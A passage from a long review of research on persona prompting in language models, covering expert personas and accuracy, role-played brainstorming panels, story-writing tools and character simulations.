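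The comparison is somewhat awkward because it matches personas from many countries against Americans. The researchers also built the personas from sampled combinations of attributes and deliberately kept unusual ones. But Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when it played the profiles of the human respondents, so the mismatch cannot fully explain the clustering.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that training a model to be a helpful assistant pulls its personas towards one character, but they could not compare models before and after that training and do not claim to have shown the effect. Extra training for role-play narrowed the range of personas further in both cases they studied, and turning off Qwen3-32B's reasoning made little difference. They tested no general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

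In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between personas in a model's internal activations as they added detail to the descriptions. In an instruction-trained Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell by 59%, from 14.4 units for personas with only an age and a gender to 5.9 for the most detailed personas. It fell by roughly 35% in the version without instruction training, so this training seems to strengthen the effect but not to be its only cause.

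Detail also made some predictions worse. Forecasts of which marketing emails would get high engagement were right 70% of the time when personas had just an age and a gender, and 59% of the time when they had detailed customer profiles. This suggests that longer biographies don't reliably make personas more distinct. The result is compatible with the gains from ordinary personas in the fitness-product experiment, which compared them with no persona at all.

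### Never different, or no longer different

Two agents may give the same answer because they were alike from the start or because they became alike by talking. Only the first explanation is possible for Xiao and colleagues' personas. Both could apply to Chen and colleagues' teams, and comparing final proposals from the five kinds of team cannot distinguish between them.

Collecting each persona's ideas before and after a discussion can show whether the discussion made them more alike. Straub and colleagues' Doctor and Nurse had overlapping ideas even when they worked apart, whereas their Doctor and VR Engineer became more alike in conversation. The first pair needs different personas or a different model, but the second may only need to work apart for longer.

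## Expert personas: better fit to the request, worse recall of facts

In simulated research teams, an agent's seniority comes from a sentence or two in its prompt. People using a single chatbot often write the same kind of sentence, such as "You are an expert in tax law", hoping for an answer that is more accurate or closer to what they need. Researchers have found different results for these two goals.

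### Experts, mechanics and mothers

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) provided much of the early evidence for expert personas in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. They tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, asking which answer it would choose "if you were" a particular kind of person. On average, the model scored highest as an expert in the exact subject, lower as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and lower still as an expert in another field.

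In another experiment, models described birds and cars without naming them, and an image-recognition program used the descriptions to identify the birds and cars in photographs. ChatGPT's descriptions worked about twice as well when it played the matching expert (an ornithologist for birds, a car mechanic for cars). When ChatGPT played a two-year-old, the program identified about 4% of the cars from its descriptions, compared with 54.9% when it played a twenty-year-old.

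A persona can clearly make a model do worse, since ChatGPT knows more about cars than the toddler it is asked to play. The mechanic persona may have worsened the descriptions of birds for the same reason. Salewski and colleagues compared expert personas with neutral ones such as "average person", but not with a prompt that had no persona, so their results don't show that an expert persona improves on a model's ordinary answers.

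In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, including lawyer, ecologist and mother, on 2,410 MMLU questions with open models from four families. No role did significantly better than having no role, and some did worse. Roles from the question's field did only slightly better than other roles.

Accuracy rose when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers, but a model that gets 162 attempts at a four-option question will often be right by luck. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing at random.

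### Names and favourite colours

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results for expert personas. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Narrower experts did slightly better, gaining about 0.8 percentage points with each step in specialization, such as from history to ancient history to Minoan civilization.

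The researchers also tried details that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". These had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks, usually a harmful one, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. Their measure takes the worst of twelve names or six colours, so it exaggerates the typical effect. Still, when they analysed all the results together, names and colours lowered accuracy on average.

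Larger models were no more robust to irrelevant details in the persona. Telling a model to ignore such details, or having it answer without a persona first and then revise, helped only the models with at least 70 billion parameters and made the smaller ones worse. A developer who gives an expert persona a name and a biography for realism may therefore lose some of whatever the expertise adds.

### Higher scores for style, lower scores for recall

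Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that earlier results conflict because personas help with some kinds of task and harm others. They tested six open models, five of which have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Eight of their twelve personas were experts, and the other four were defined by a general attitude, such as the Critic and the Safety Monitor. Each persona came in three lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens.

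MT-Bench measured the quality of written answers with 80 two-part requests in eight categories. A model judge, Qwen3-32B, scored each answer from 1 to 10. With the longest expert personas, scores rose by 0.65 for extraction (finding particular information in a text), 0.60 for STEM explanations and 0.40 for reasoning. They fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest.

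The MT-Bench changes are less certain than they look because they appear to come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with only ten requests per category. In that model's full results, extraction improved by only 0.20. The error margins on its two coding scores are 0.58 and 1.0, so the 0.65 loss in coding could easily be noise. Llama-3.1-8B improved more in extraction, from 5.55 to 7.20. Mistral-7B got worse in all eight categories, and its average dropped from 8.74 to 7.16.

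MMLU has 14,042 questions, so chance is less of a concern there, but the scoring method matters. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D instead of having it write an answer, which left no room for reasoning. With a "helpful assistant" persona, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.0% on miscellaneous subjects but 21.8% on social science, below the 25% expected from guessing. The persona probably disturbed the model's choice of letter, since a loss of knowledge in social science alone seems unlikely.

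The loss may also depend on the details of the test. Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 162 short roles significantly affected Qwen2.5-7B.

### What the judge liked about an email

One MT-Bench task is to write a professional email asking a supervisor for feedback on a quarterly financial report. Without a persona, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a brief note asking for thoughts on the analysis and conclusions, which scored 7. With the persona of a professional writer, it wrote a version that scored 9 and added a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list of points for the supervisor to consider: the accuracy of the data analysis, the presentation style and the clarity of the conclusions.

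Hu, Rostami and Thomason use the email to illustrate better format (the subject line and list), tone (the courtesy) and "intent following" (presumably the three specific points). The printed request doesn't mention those points, though it may have been shortened. If the full request named all three, the second email did follow it more closely, because the first leaves out presentation style. If it didn't, the model guessed, and a user worried about one doubtful revenue figure would have to rewrite the list.

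The user wants useful comments from a supervisor. A numbered list might achieve that, but so might a short note if the supervisor dislikes long emails. The judge had no information about the supervisor, so it could reward only what generally looks like a good professional email.

Model judges seem to give too much credit for this kind of polish. Hu, Rostami and Thomason say that the STEM persona adds no knowledge but produces a structure closer to what the judge expects. Elsewhere in their study, Mistral-7B graded its own answers and chose the mathematician persona's version in 68 of 100 comparisons, but the model's mathematics score from the separate judge fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with that persona. That judge could evidently detect bad mathematics, but an email has no correct answer to check, so presentation probably affects its score more.

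The trade-off is easier to see when different qualities are scored separately. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini's answers to 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. With the best method of choosing a role, the score for expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over six qualities hardly changed.

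Roles slightly improved responses to requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs (4.40 compared with 4.38 without a role). They made responses worse when the request was for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation (4.32 compared with 4.44 without a role). An expert's extra terminology and caveats can make an explanation harder to understand.

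### Two stages of training

Hu, Rostami and Thomason attribute their results to when a model acquires each ability. Pretraining gives it facts and some ability to reason. Instruction training then teaches it to follow requests, adopt a tone, use a suitable format and refuse harmful requests. A persona is an instruction, so it strengthens the behaviour learned in instruction training. They suggest it also puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall.

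In one example, Mistral-7B had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a pair of ones gives a lower total. With a mathematician persona, it incorrectly counted nine outcomes with a total below 3. The long version of this persona includes an instruction to double-check every arithmetic operation.

Some results fit this account. Longer personas improved style and safety more, but also lowered MMLU scores more. With the long Safety Monitor persona, refusals of jailbreak prompts rose from 42 of 79 (53.2%) to 56 of 79 (70.9%). Models trained more to obey system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) tended to show both effects more strongly.

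The researchers also tested two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On reasoning tasks, one of them improved from 5.35 to 6.35 with the matching expert persona, but it averaged 6.24 across all twelve personas, so most of the gain seems to come from having extra text in the prompt. Both models refused almost no harmful requests, with or without a persona, and the researchers infer that a persona can strengthen only behaviour that training has left in place.

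The division between the two kinds of task is harder to defend. The researchers list reasoning without examples as a pretraining ability, but they attribute the improvement in MT-Bench's reasoning category to better structure. STEM explanations depend on facts at least as much as humanities answers do, yet STEM improved and humanities declined. Without an independent way to classify tasks, the account can explain almost any pattern after the fact.

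### PRISM: using a persona only where it helps

If personas help with some requests and harm others, a system could apply them selectively. Hu, Rostami and Thomason built one called PRISM (Persona Routing via Intent-based Self-Modeling), which needs only a list of subject areas and a template for writing personas. Training has five steps:

1. The model writes requests that might benefit from each persona.
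2. It answers each request twice, once with the persona and once without.
3. It compares the two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times, which reduces the bias towards whichever answer comes first.
4. A small classifier, the gate, learns to predict from a request whether the persona's answer would win.
5. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, learns to produce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.

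In the last step, training reduces the difference between two probability distributions,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\|\,P_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the request, $c$ is the persona, $\theta$ is the original model's weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the adapter. The first distribution is the original model with the persona in its prompt, and the second is the adapted model without it. When a new request arrives, the gate gives it a score $R(x)$ between 0 and 1. The adapter switches on if the score is at least 0.5. Otherwise the original model answers unchanged.

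The table compares PRISM with the original models and with ordinary prompts that use the matching expert.

| Model and method | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 7.56 | 71.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, expert prompt | 7.53 | 69.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM | 7.76 | 71.7 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, no persona | 8.74 | 59.8 | 85.5 |
| Mistral-7B, expert prompt | 7.16 | 58.4 | 87.4 |
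| Mistral-7B, PRISM | 8.99 | 59.8 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no persona | 7.23 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, expert prompt | 7.46 | 46.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRISM | 7.76 | 68.4 | 52.9 |

PRISM avoided the losses on MMLU mostly by leaving its adapter off. On Qwen2.5-7B, its gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of safety prompts. An adapter without a gate lowered that model's MMLU score to 67.4%, so the gate protects recall. On the two reasoning models, the gate sent at least 97% of requests to the original model, and the results barely changed.

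The MT-Bench gains, between 0.20 and 0.53, are modest for a test of 80 requests. The gate's final accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B was also only 68.8%, while always choosing the original model would have been right for 53% of the training requests. PRISM can succeed where Zheng and colleagues' predictions failed because recognizing the kinds of request that suit a persona's style is easier than finding the one role that would produce the right answer to a particular factual question.

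The "intent" in PRISM's name refers to the kind of request. The gate has no information about the user beyond the request, and it learned from the model's own preferences. In the email example, it could learn that the model prefers a polished draft, but not whether the supervisor would prefer one.

### Facts on a current model

In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested expert personas on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer model. The personas came from a public collection of 503 professional profiles, with a median length of about 2,500 words. Each covers a profession's methods, tools, common mistakes and reporting standards. Kassis compared the matching profile with four alternatives: its opening sentence alone, a general guide to scientific rigour, a profile from an unrelated field and the plain prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

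Across 4,488 questions from nine science tests, the matching profile changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 percentage points relative to the plain prompt (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). The opening sentence made almost no difference (about −0.1 points). Unrelated profiles, such as a quantum-computing scientist for neurology questions, did about as well as matching ones. The large losses seen in small models may therefore not occur in current ones, at least when the model can write out its answer, but there is still no sign of a gain in accuracy.

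Long profiles also made each answer 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive and hurt agents that used software tools to solve 60 bioinformatics problems. Those agents solved 46.7% of the problems with the profile and 56.7% without it. The program sent the whole profile to the model again at every step, so agents with a profile ran out of tokens or time in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 without one. In the first of the three runs, agents that finished within the limits did equally well with and without the profile. Kassis works for the company that created the profiles, so he had little reason to want this result.

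### Expert depth against explicit instructions

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well answers from eight models, including several from 2026, fit the request. They took requests from real conversations in which a user had given a chatbot a role, and made a second version of each without the role. They added the same rules to both versions, such as a fixed number of sentences, a forbidden word or an exact closing phrase. A program checked whether the answer obeyed every rule, and a model judge scored its expert depth from 1 to 5.

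| Model | Rules obeyed, no persona (%) | Rules obeyed, persona (%) | Depth, no persona | Depth, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5 | 55.6 | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0 | 58.9 | 1.99 | 2.04 |

Personas made all eight models 17 to 30 points worse at following the rules. Answers became clearly deeper in six models, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama-3.3-70B. Neither effect was simply a result of longer answers. Three people who scored a sample agreed well with the judge about depth.

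In one pair of answers, a user wanted Python examples for predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. The plain answer described a generic prediction method. With the words "as a data scientist" added to the request, the answer included a warning that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. It scored 4.2 for depth, compared with 1.0 for the plain answer. A clinician would probably find the second answer more useful if the medical details are right, but the depth score doesn't show whether they are. Personas also led some models to add more unsupported statistics and names, largely because the models wrote more.

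These results and Hu, Rostami and Thomason's finding that personas improve format come from tests that measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. The MT-Bench judge gave credit for a professional-looking format, while Ji and colleagues' program checked for the format the user had specified. A model playing an expert may write the document that such an expert would normally produce and fail to follow the user's rules. Compliance fell most for rules about the content of the text rather than its layout.

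The drop is surprisingly large for a change of a few words, and other researchers should try to reproduce it. If it holds, whether to use a persona depends on which part of the request matters more. Suppose the volunteer with the broken umbrellas asks for exactly five projects, none of which needs a drill. A model playing a toy designer might explain how to cover the sharp ends of the spokes, which she hadn't thought to ask about. But she would need to check that the answer still has five projects and that none of them needs a drill.

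## People who brainstorm with a panel of role-played colleagues

A user who sees only the finished answer has to check it against everything she asked for. If she takes part while the agents work, she can correct a misunderstanding early or change her mind. *Toward User-Orchestrated Human–Multi-Agent Teams for Co-Creation*, a 2026 position paper, recommends involving the user this way in creative work because its goals change along the way. Quan, Albassam and colleagues (2025) built and tested such a system, MultiColleagues, in *Towards AI as Colleagues*. Its agents stop after every message and wait for the user, whereas the agents in LLM Discussion talk only to one another.

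### How a session runs

The user enters a problem and picks from nine AI colleagues, all played by GPT-4o. Each has a job in product development, such as UX (user experience) Designer, Software Engineer, Market Analyst or AI Ethics Advisor. Each persona is a short paragraph about the job, its usual concerns and how much the colleague talks. For example, the Brand Strategist talks a lot and the Data Scientist is often quiet.

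A session then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model chooses which colleague speaks next, by ranking who would have the strongest urge or most relevant comment. The program adds some randomness to the choice.
2. That colleague writes one or two casual sentences.
3. The program pauses. The user can type a reply, click "Continue" or call a facilitator.

The user can also switch between two modes. Explore mode prompts the colleagues for unconventional or even wild ideas. Focus mode prompts them to judge and merge the existing ideas without adding new ones. The facilitator sums up the discussion in a sentence, asks the user whether to keep exploring or start narrowing down, and suggests a next step. It can also step in without being asked if the discussion has drifted.

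When a conversation passes 15 messages, the program saves space by summarizing the colleagues' older messages, but it keeps the user's and the facilitator's word for word. If the user said at the start that the product must not record anyone, that sentence stays in every later prompt, although the model may still not follow it.

### Karaoke in a driverless car

One participant, a professional designer, asked how to support karaoke in autonomous vehicles. The designer picked the User Researcher, the Data Scientist and the Software Engineer.

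In explore mode, the group discussed safety and feasibility (choosing songs by voice, noise cancelling, hands-free lyrics) and singing together (duets, karaoke battles, links to people elsewhere), but did not prioritize the remote links. In focus mode, it settled on "Trustworthy mood-aware Karaoke", a concept that balances the passengers' experience against privacy and simplicity and processes data locally.

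The designer's choices shaped this result. The concept suits the team the designer chose, since mood sensing is the kind of feature a data scientist would raise and local processing is an engineer's concern. A Brand Strategist and a Market Analyst might have produced a different concept, though a single session can't confirm that. The timing of the switch also mattered because the focus prompt rules out new ideas. An idea that hadn't come up by then could enter the concept only if the designer typed it in or a colleague broke the rule.

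The designer also asked ChatGPT the same question. Its topics included limits on interaction while the car is moving, brightness for day and night, and songs matched to the length of the trip. Voice control and readable lyrics came up in both sessions. ChatGPT's topics read more like an interface specification, while the panel's read more like a product pitch. A designer might want either, depending on the stage of the project.

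### What the participants thought

Twenty people spent about ten minutes each with MultiColleagues and ChatGPT, both running GPT-4o. Each person chose one problem to work on with both systems, and half started with MultiColleagues. Fifteen were students, many of them in computing, and five were early-career professionals. They rated their agreement with statements about each system from 1 to 7. The *p*-values come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare each person's two ratings.

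| Participants' ratings | MultiColleagues | ChatGPT | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt like a helpful teammate | 5.75 | 5.05 | .046 |
| Everyone contributed their strengths | 6.05 | 5.05 | < .01 |
| Engagement and flow | 5.70 | 4.45 | .014 |
| Creative exploration | 6.00 | 4.95 | .018 |
| Enriched the process | 5.80 | 5.00 | .054 |
| Outcome quality and novelty | 5.95 | 4.97 | < .01 |
| Could guide ideas to own needs | 5.85 | 5.40 | .436 |
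| Felt in control | 5.80 | 4.40 | .033 |
| Could shift between exploring and focusing | 5.90 | 4.60 | .023 |
| Would use again | 6.15 | 5.50 | .098 |

The panel gave people a stronger sense of working with someone (social presence). One participant reported forgetting that the colleagues were AI, and another compared the session to being a project manager chatting with their team on Slack. The result for the teammate question ($p = .046$) is weak evidence by itself, because it is one of ten comparisons in a study of twenty people.

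The "outcome quality and novelty" score averages people's ratings of two statements, one that the system led to more creative solutions than they would have found alone and one that it offered useful perspectives. Neither rating measures how good or how new the ideas were, so the label overstates what the score covers.

The row about guiding ideas to one's own needs is the closest to user intent, and the difference in that row could easily be due to chance. People felt more in control with the panel, but they did not report being clearly better at getting what they needed from it.

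### Originality and elaboration

The participants were the only people who rated the results. The only outside assessment came from GPT-5, which scored originality at 3.78 out of 5 for MultiColleagues and 3.59 for ChatGPT. This difference was not statistically significant ($p = .202$), and Quan and colleagues did not check GPT-5's scores against human ones. The scoring prompt also told GPT-5 to rate "user input sentences", so it may have judged what participants typed more than the ideas they ended up with. The study therefore shows that participants felt more creative with the panel, but it does not establish whether they were more creative.

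The claim of deeper elaboration rests mainly on participants spending longer on each main topic with the panel (2.93 minutes) than with ChatGPT (1.39 minutes). But a panel that produces two sentences at a time will take longer over any topic, and the number of subtopics per main topic was about the same (3.72 with the panel and 3.86 with ChatGPT). Multiplying the average rates by the average session lengths gives roughly 5 main topics and 16 subtopics in a panel session, compared with 8 and 30 in a ChatGPT session, even though the ChatGPT sessions were three minutes shorter. Some participants valued the panel's slower pace. One described ChatGPT's long first answer as a presentation to read, whereas the panel's few points invited a reply.

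In Quan and colleagues' study, people wrote an average of 105 words to the panel and 51 to ChatGPT. The panel sessions were longer, but people also wrote more words per minute in them (8.1 compared with 5.1).

### Complaints

The panel's independence had drawbacks. Several participants said the discussion drifted and they had to pull it back, and one said this took "firm willpower". Another felt subtle social pressure from the overlapping voices.

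Others found the colleagues too confined to their professions. One said that hearing from a new colleague was like being given another island when the existing territory still had gaps. A student working on a narrow machine-learning problem got little from colleagues in additional occupations and would have preferred several specialists from the same field, some senior enough to criticize with authority. The volunteer with the broken umbrellas would have a similar difficulty, since none of the nine colleagues teaches children or repairs anything.

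ChatGPT was better at concrete detail, such as sample data for a participant who wanted to process a dataset. Some people planned to find an idea with the panel and then take it to ChatGPT to work out the steps.

### What differed besides the personas

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of role-play. MultiColleagues also had very short messages, a casual tone, pauses, mode buttons, a facilitator, highlighted key phrases and a two-minute tutorial, while ChatGPT had its ordinary interface. Several of the panel's advantages follow almost directly from these features. For example, a system with a button for switching between exploring and focusing should score higher on a question about switching between them. Participants who praised their sense of control mostly mentioned the modes and the chance to cut in between short turns.

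A fairer baseline would be one agent without a persona that writes two sentences at a time, pauses after each message and has the same buttons. If people liked it as much as the panel, the personas would add little to the panel's appeal. They may still help people keep track of ideas, since participants said named colleagues made it easier to remember where an idea came from and whom to ask for more.

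In *Towards Understanding The Impact of Generative AI Agent Roles In Collaborative Problem-Solving*, Mukhopadhyay, Luther and colleagues (2026) had 24 people solve problems in teams with no AI, with an AI peer and with an AI facilitator. In their preliminary results, the facilitator gave light support but had little effect on outcomes. The peer sometimes helped by giving a timely hint or remembering things, but it also interrupted the team's flow and encouraged over-reliance.

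A panel may add less to the ideas of newer reasoning models, since discussion rules hardly affected the creativity of o3's ideas in Hu and colleagues' experiment. It could still affect the user's pace and participation, because that effect depends on how the user receives the text.

### NarrativeLoom: choosing what happens next

In *NarrativeLoom*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a story-writing system whose user steers mainly by choosing, whereas a panel's user steers by talking. They based the system on the psychologist Donald Campbell's theory that creative thought first produces variations without knowing which will succeed, and then keeps the promising ones. The writer chooses which of the personas' variations to keep.

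The writer begins with a short story idea. Ten GPT-4o personas, each specializing in a genre such as mystery, romance, horror or comedy, then each propose a next story beat, a unit with a setting, characters and a few events. Each persona works without access to the others' proposals. A program checks the beats for contradictions with the story so far and ranks consistent ones higher, but it discards none, so a writer who wants a dead character to return can still choose that beat. The writer picks a beat and edits it if necessary, and the model expands it into 800 to 1,000 words, which become part of the context for the next ten proposals.

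The writer can steer the story by picking a beat or by editing it before it is expanded. Picking takes one click and helps when the writer can recognize a good turn but can't describe it in advance. Editing lets the writer fix a wrong event while it is still one line long. The writer can also change direction at every beat without discarding the earlier ones.

Ma and colleagues compared NarrativeLoom with a custom chatbot that ran on the same model. The 50 people in the analysis, all native English speakers with degrees, used each system for 20 minutes and rated it from 1 to 5. They could not see which persona had written each suggestion.

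| Ratings by 50 writers | NarrativeLoom | Chatbot | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of story possibilities | 4.08 | 3.66 | Yes ($p = .037$) |
| Novelty | 4.20 | 3.94 | No |
| Coherence | 3.88 | 4.20 | No |
| Customization | 4.10 | 3.98 | No |
| Usability | 4.42 | 4.36 | No |
| Engagement | 4.00 | 3.96 | No |

Customization measured how well the system responded to the writer's preferences and direction. It was the measure closest to intent, and as with the panel, it barely changed. The result may slightly overstate how well NarrativeLoom did, because Ma and colleagues excluded people who completed fewer than two beats with it, and some of them may have disliked it.

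Historical and dystopian beats were the most popular openings, and mystery beats were the most popular overall. Ma and colleagues describe this as strategic use of personas, but the personas were anonymous, so the writers could only respond to the content of each beat.

Outside readers were far more enthusiastic about NarrativeLoom than the writers were. Four professionals, including screenwriters and a journalist, preferred its stories to the chatbot's in 38 of 40 comparisons. Its stories passed an average of 9.72 of 14 creative-writing tests, while the chatbot's passed 5.00. The experts praised NarrativeLoom's stories for showing events in scenes, whereas the chatbot's summarized them.

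But NarrativeLoom's stories averaged 3,803 words and the chatbot's 1,908. Longer stories have more room for scenes, dialogue and character, which raise scores on several of the tests. The persona prompts also set targets such as the share of dialogue, which helps explain why dialogue made up 30% of NarrativeLoom's text and 16% of the chatbot's. Comparing NarrativeLoom with a chatbot told to write long scenes full of dialogue would better test the ten genres.

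The experts were also judging a lot of prose written by GPT-4o. Four clicks would produce about as many words as the average story contained. One screenwriter whom Ma and colleagues interviewed before building the system tied ownership to making the final decisions. By that standard, the stories belong to the people who chose the beats, though a writer who cares about the sentences might disagree.

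Whether choosing suits writers probably depends on how settled their intent is. One participant thought the chatbot was better for someone who already has a rough story, and NarrativeLoom was better for people who want to write "but are not sure what story to tell." Less experienced writers found NarrativeLoom more novel than the chatbot (4.26 versus 3.78). Experienced writers saw no real difference and found the chatbot easier to use. These differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

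### Constella: characters that help a writer decide

In *Constella*, Park, Park and Lim (2026) describe a tool that helps writers invent a cast of characters but leaves the prose to them. Its personas are the writer's own characters. They designed the tool after interviewing 14 writers with an average of 12 years' experience. The writers found it hard to invent new characters who would affect the existing ones, and to keep characters distinct. Many worked out how two characters related by imagining them in a scene that would never appear in the story.

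Constella borrows three features from social media. Friends Discovery suggests three characters connected to an existing one. Journals produces diary entries by several characters on a shared theme. Comments lets the characters respond to one another's entries. A writer might request entries by two sisters about their father's funeral, then read the younger sister's comment on the elder's entry and realize that the younger resents the elder, when the writer had assumed the reverse.

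The output is deliberately unsuitable for pasting into a novel. The writer has to interpret a diary entry, and decides who the character is by interpreting or rejecting it. This approach treats the writer's intent as something to discover, whereas NarrativeLoom gives the writer options for the next part of the text. The characters also don't act out the plot, so they can't move it away from what the author intends, as characters in a freely running story can.

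Eleven writers used Constella for seven or eight days while planning a full-length story. Park and colleagues report that comparing characters' thoughts suggested new scenes, that the characters' comments brought out emotional tensions, and that the writers paid attention to minor characters they might otherwise have neglected. The writers felt that the tool complemented their work without weakening their authority over it. A week of real planning is more informative about changing intent than a ten-minute session. However, the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the characters' interactions, since asking an ordinary chatbot for diary entries might also have worked.

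### Does the panel do the thinking?

Ghosh and Rintel (2025), in *YES AND*, worry that elaborate persona systems encourage cognitive offloading, in which people hand over mental work to a tool. If a panel gives detailed answers from every angle, users may have little to do except agree, and over time they could become worse at generating ideas themselves.

In response, they designed a simpler panel that says less. It has a Designer, an Engineer and a Machine Learning Researcher, plus a summarizing agent called the Sage. Every agent rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that it can contribute to the current topic. Agents that score 7 or lower just say "hmm". Among those that score higher, the most confident one speaks briefly and may name who should go next. The agents can ask the user questions, and the user can interrupt or call the Sage at any time. The Sage is meant to give the user the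 beginnings of a solution to develop.

In one sample conversation, a user wants a feature for recalling sent emails. The Designer has the highest confidence, at 9, and asks whether the purpose is to undo accidental sends, edit the content or control delivery. The question lets the user decide the purpose, which an agent giving a longer answer would have decided without asking. In another conversation, the agents are discussing machine-learning methods for a fitness app when the user tells them to forget execution and consider the implications. The Designer responds by asking how the app would keep elderly users from overexerting themselves.

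The Sage fits the stated aim less well. In a third conversation, it gives a "solution proposal" with a product name, InsightGraph AI, and a technical design, which a user in a hurry could easily treat as finished. Ghosh and Rintel acknowledge they had not yet tested whether the system improves creativity or engagement.

For *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 employees of a technology company. In 2024, the employees brought problems from their own work to a version with the same agents, running on GPT-4. They liked being asked questions, and one felt she was helping to shape the solution. But nearly all struggled to judge how much detail to give at the start. The first replies were often too generic or settled too quickly on a specific answer.

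Over-reliance remained a risk even with short turns. Participants trusted suggestions that matched what they already had in mind, and wanted sources or explanations for the rest. One said that people are more inclined to believe agents who consult each other like colleagues. Another worried that three perspectives could make a solution feel complete when it had overlooked someone it would affect. Nearly all participants also spent more than half of the conversation with a single agent, so the panel was often closer to a single adviser.

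People said they valued colleagues who challenged them, but the agents offered little disagreement. One person wondered whether the tool would ever call something a bad idea. Adavi and colleagues concluded that the instructions kept disagreement to a minimum by telling the agents to build on one another's responses, as in the "yes, and" of improvised theatre. An agent that accepts every premise follows the user's stated intent closely but won't point out a flaw in it.

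People wrote twice as much to the MultiColleagues panel as to ChatGPT, which is slight evidence against the worry. But writing more is only a rough sign of thinking more, and none of these studies tested whether people later had better or worse ideas without the tool. Ma and colleagues raise the same question about novice writers, who might learn from the ten suggestions or come to depend on them.

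Participants in Adavi and colleagues' study suggested a more limited use for a panel, which was to prepare for talking to people. A software developer imagined testing a security plan on it before presenting the plan to the real reviewers. Others feared that the tool would replace conversations with people. One said that someone who worked out a team's new direction with agents would deprive colleagues of the chance to contribute and to learn how the idea had developed.

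## Story characters played by models depart from the author's course

In Constella, the characters write diary entries and the writer keeps control of the plot. When characters act out a story themselves, each can behave as described while the plot goes somewhere its author didn't intend. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK*. They stopped 40 stories partway through, had models play the characters from there, and compared the results with the authors' own continuations.

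### Freezing a story and letting it run

Half of the stories were English short stories that fiction magazines published in 2026. The other half were unpublished Chinese short-drama scripts, mostly romances and family dramas. Zhang and colleagues kept only stories that none of their models appeared to have memorized, so that no model could recall the author's ending.

The researchers stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through. GPT-5.6 Sol used the text before that point to write a description of the world and a persona for each main character, covering traits, speech, relationships, secrets, abilities, memories and goals. The characters did not see the rest of the story, which the researchers call the canon.

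Six models played the characters: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. In each replay, one model played the whole main cast. A separate agent, the worldkeeper, chose who acted next, worked out the consequences of each action and played the minor characters. No agent directed the plot. A replay stopped when the central conflict or every character's goal was settled, when two rounds in a row brought no material change, or when it ran out of rounds. Each model played each story once, for 240 replays in total.

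### Removing the persona from a single decision

One of the English stories takes place in a town that has pumped its lake dry. Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter, has discovered that any cup touched by a woman called Yola pours endless clean water. This annoys Yola, who wants wine. Sela hopes to restore the town's water supply, and when the story pauses she is following Yola to learn how the magic works. Sela's persona describes her as a persistent investigator who puts other people's needs before her own comfort.

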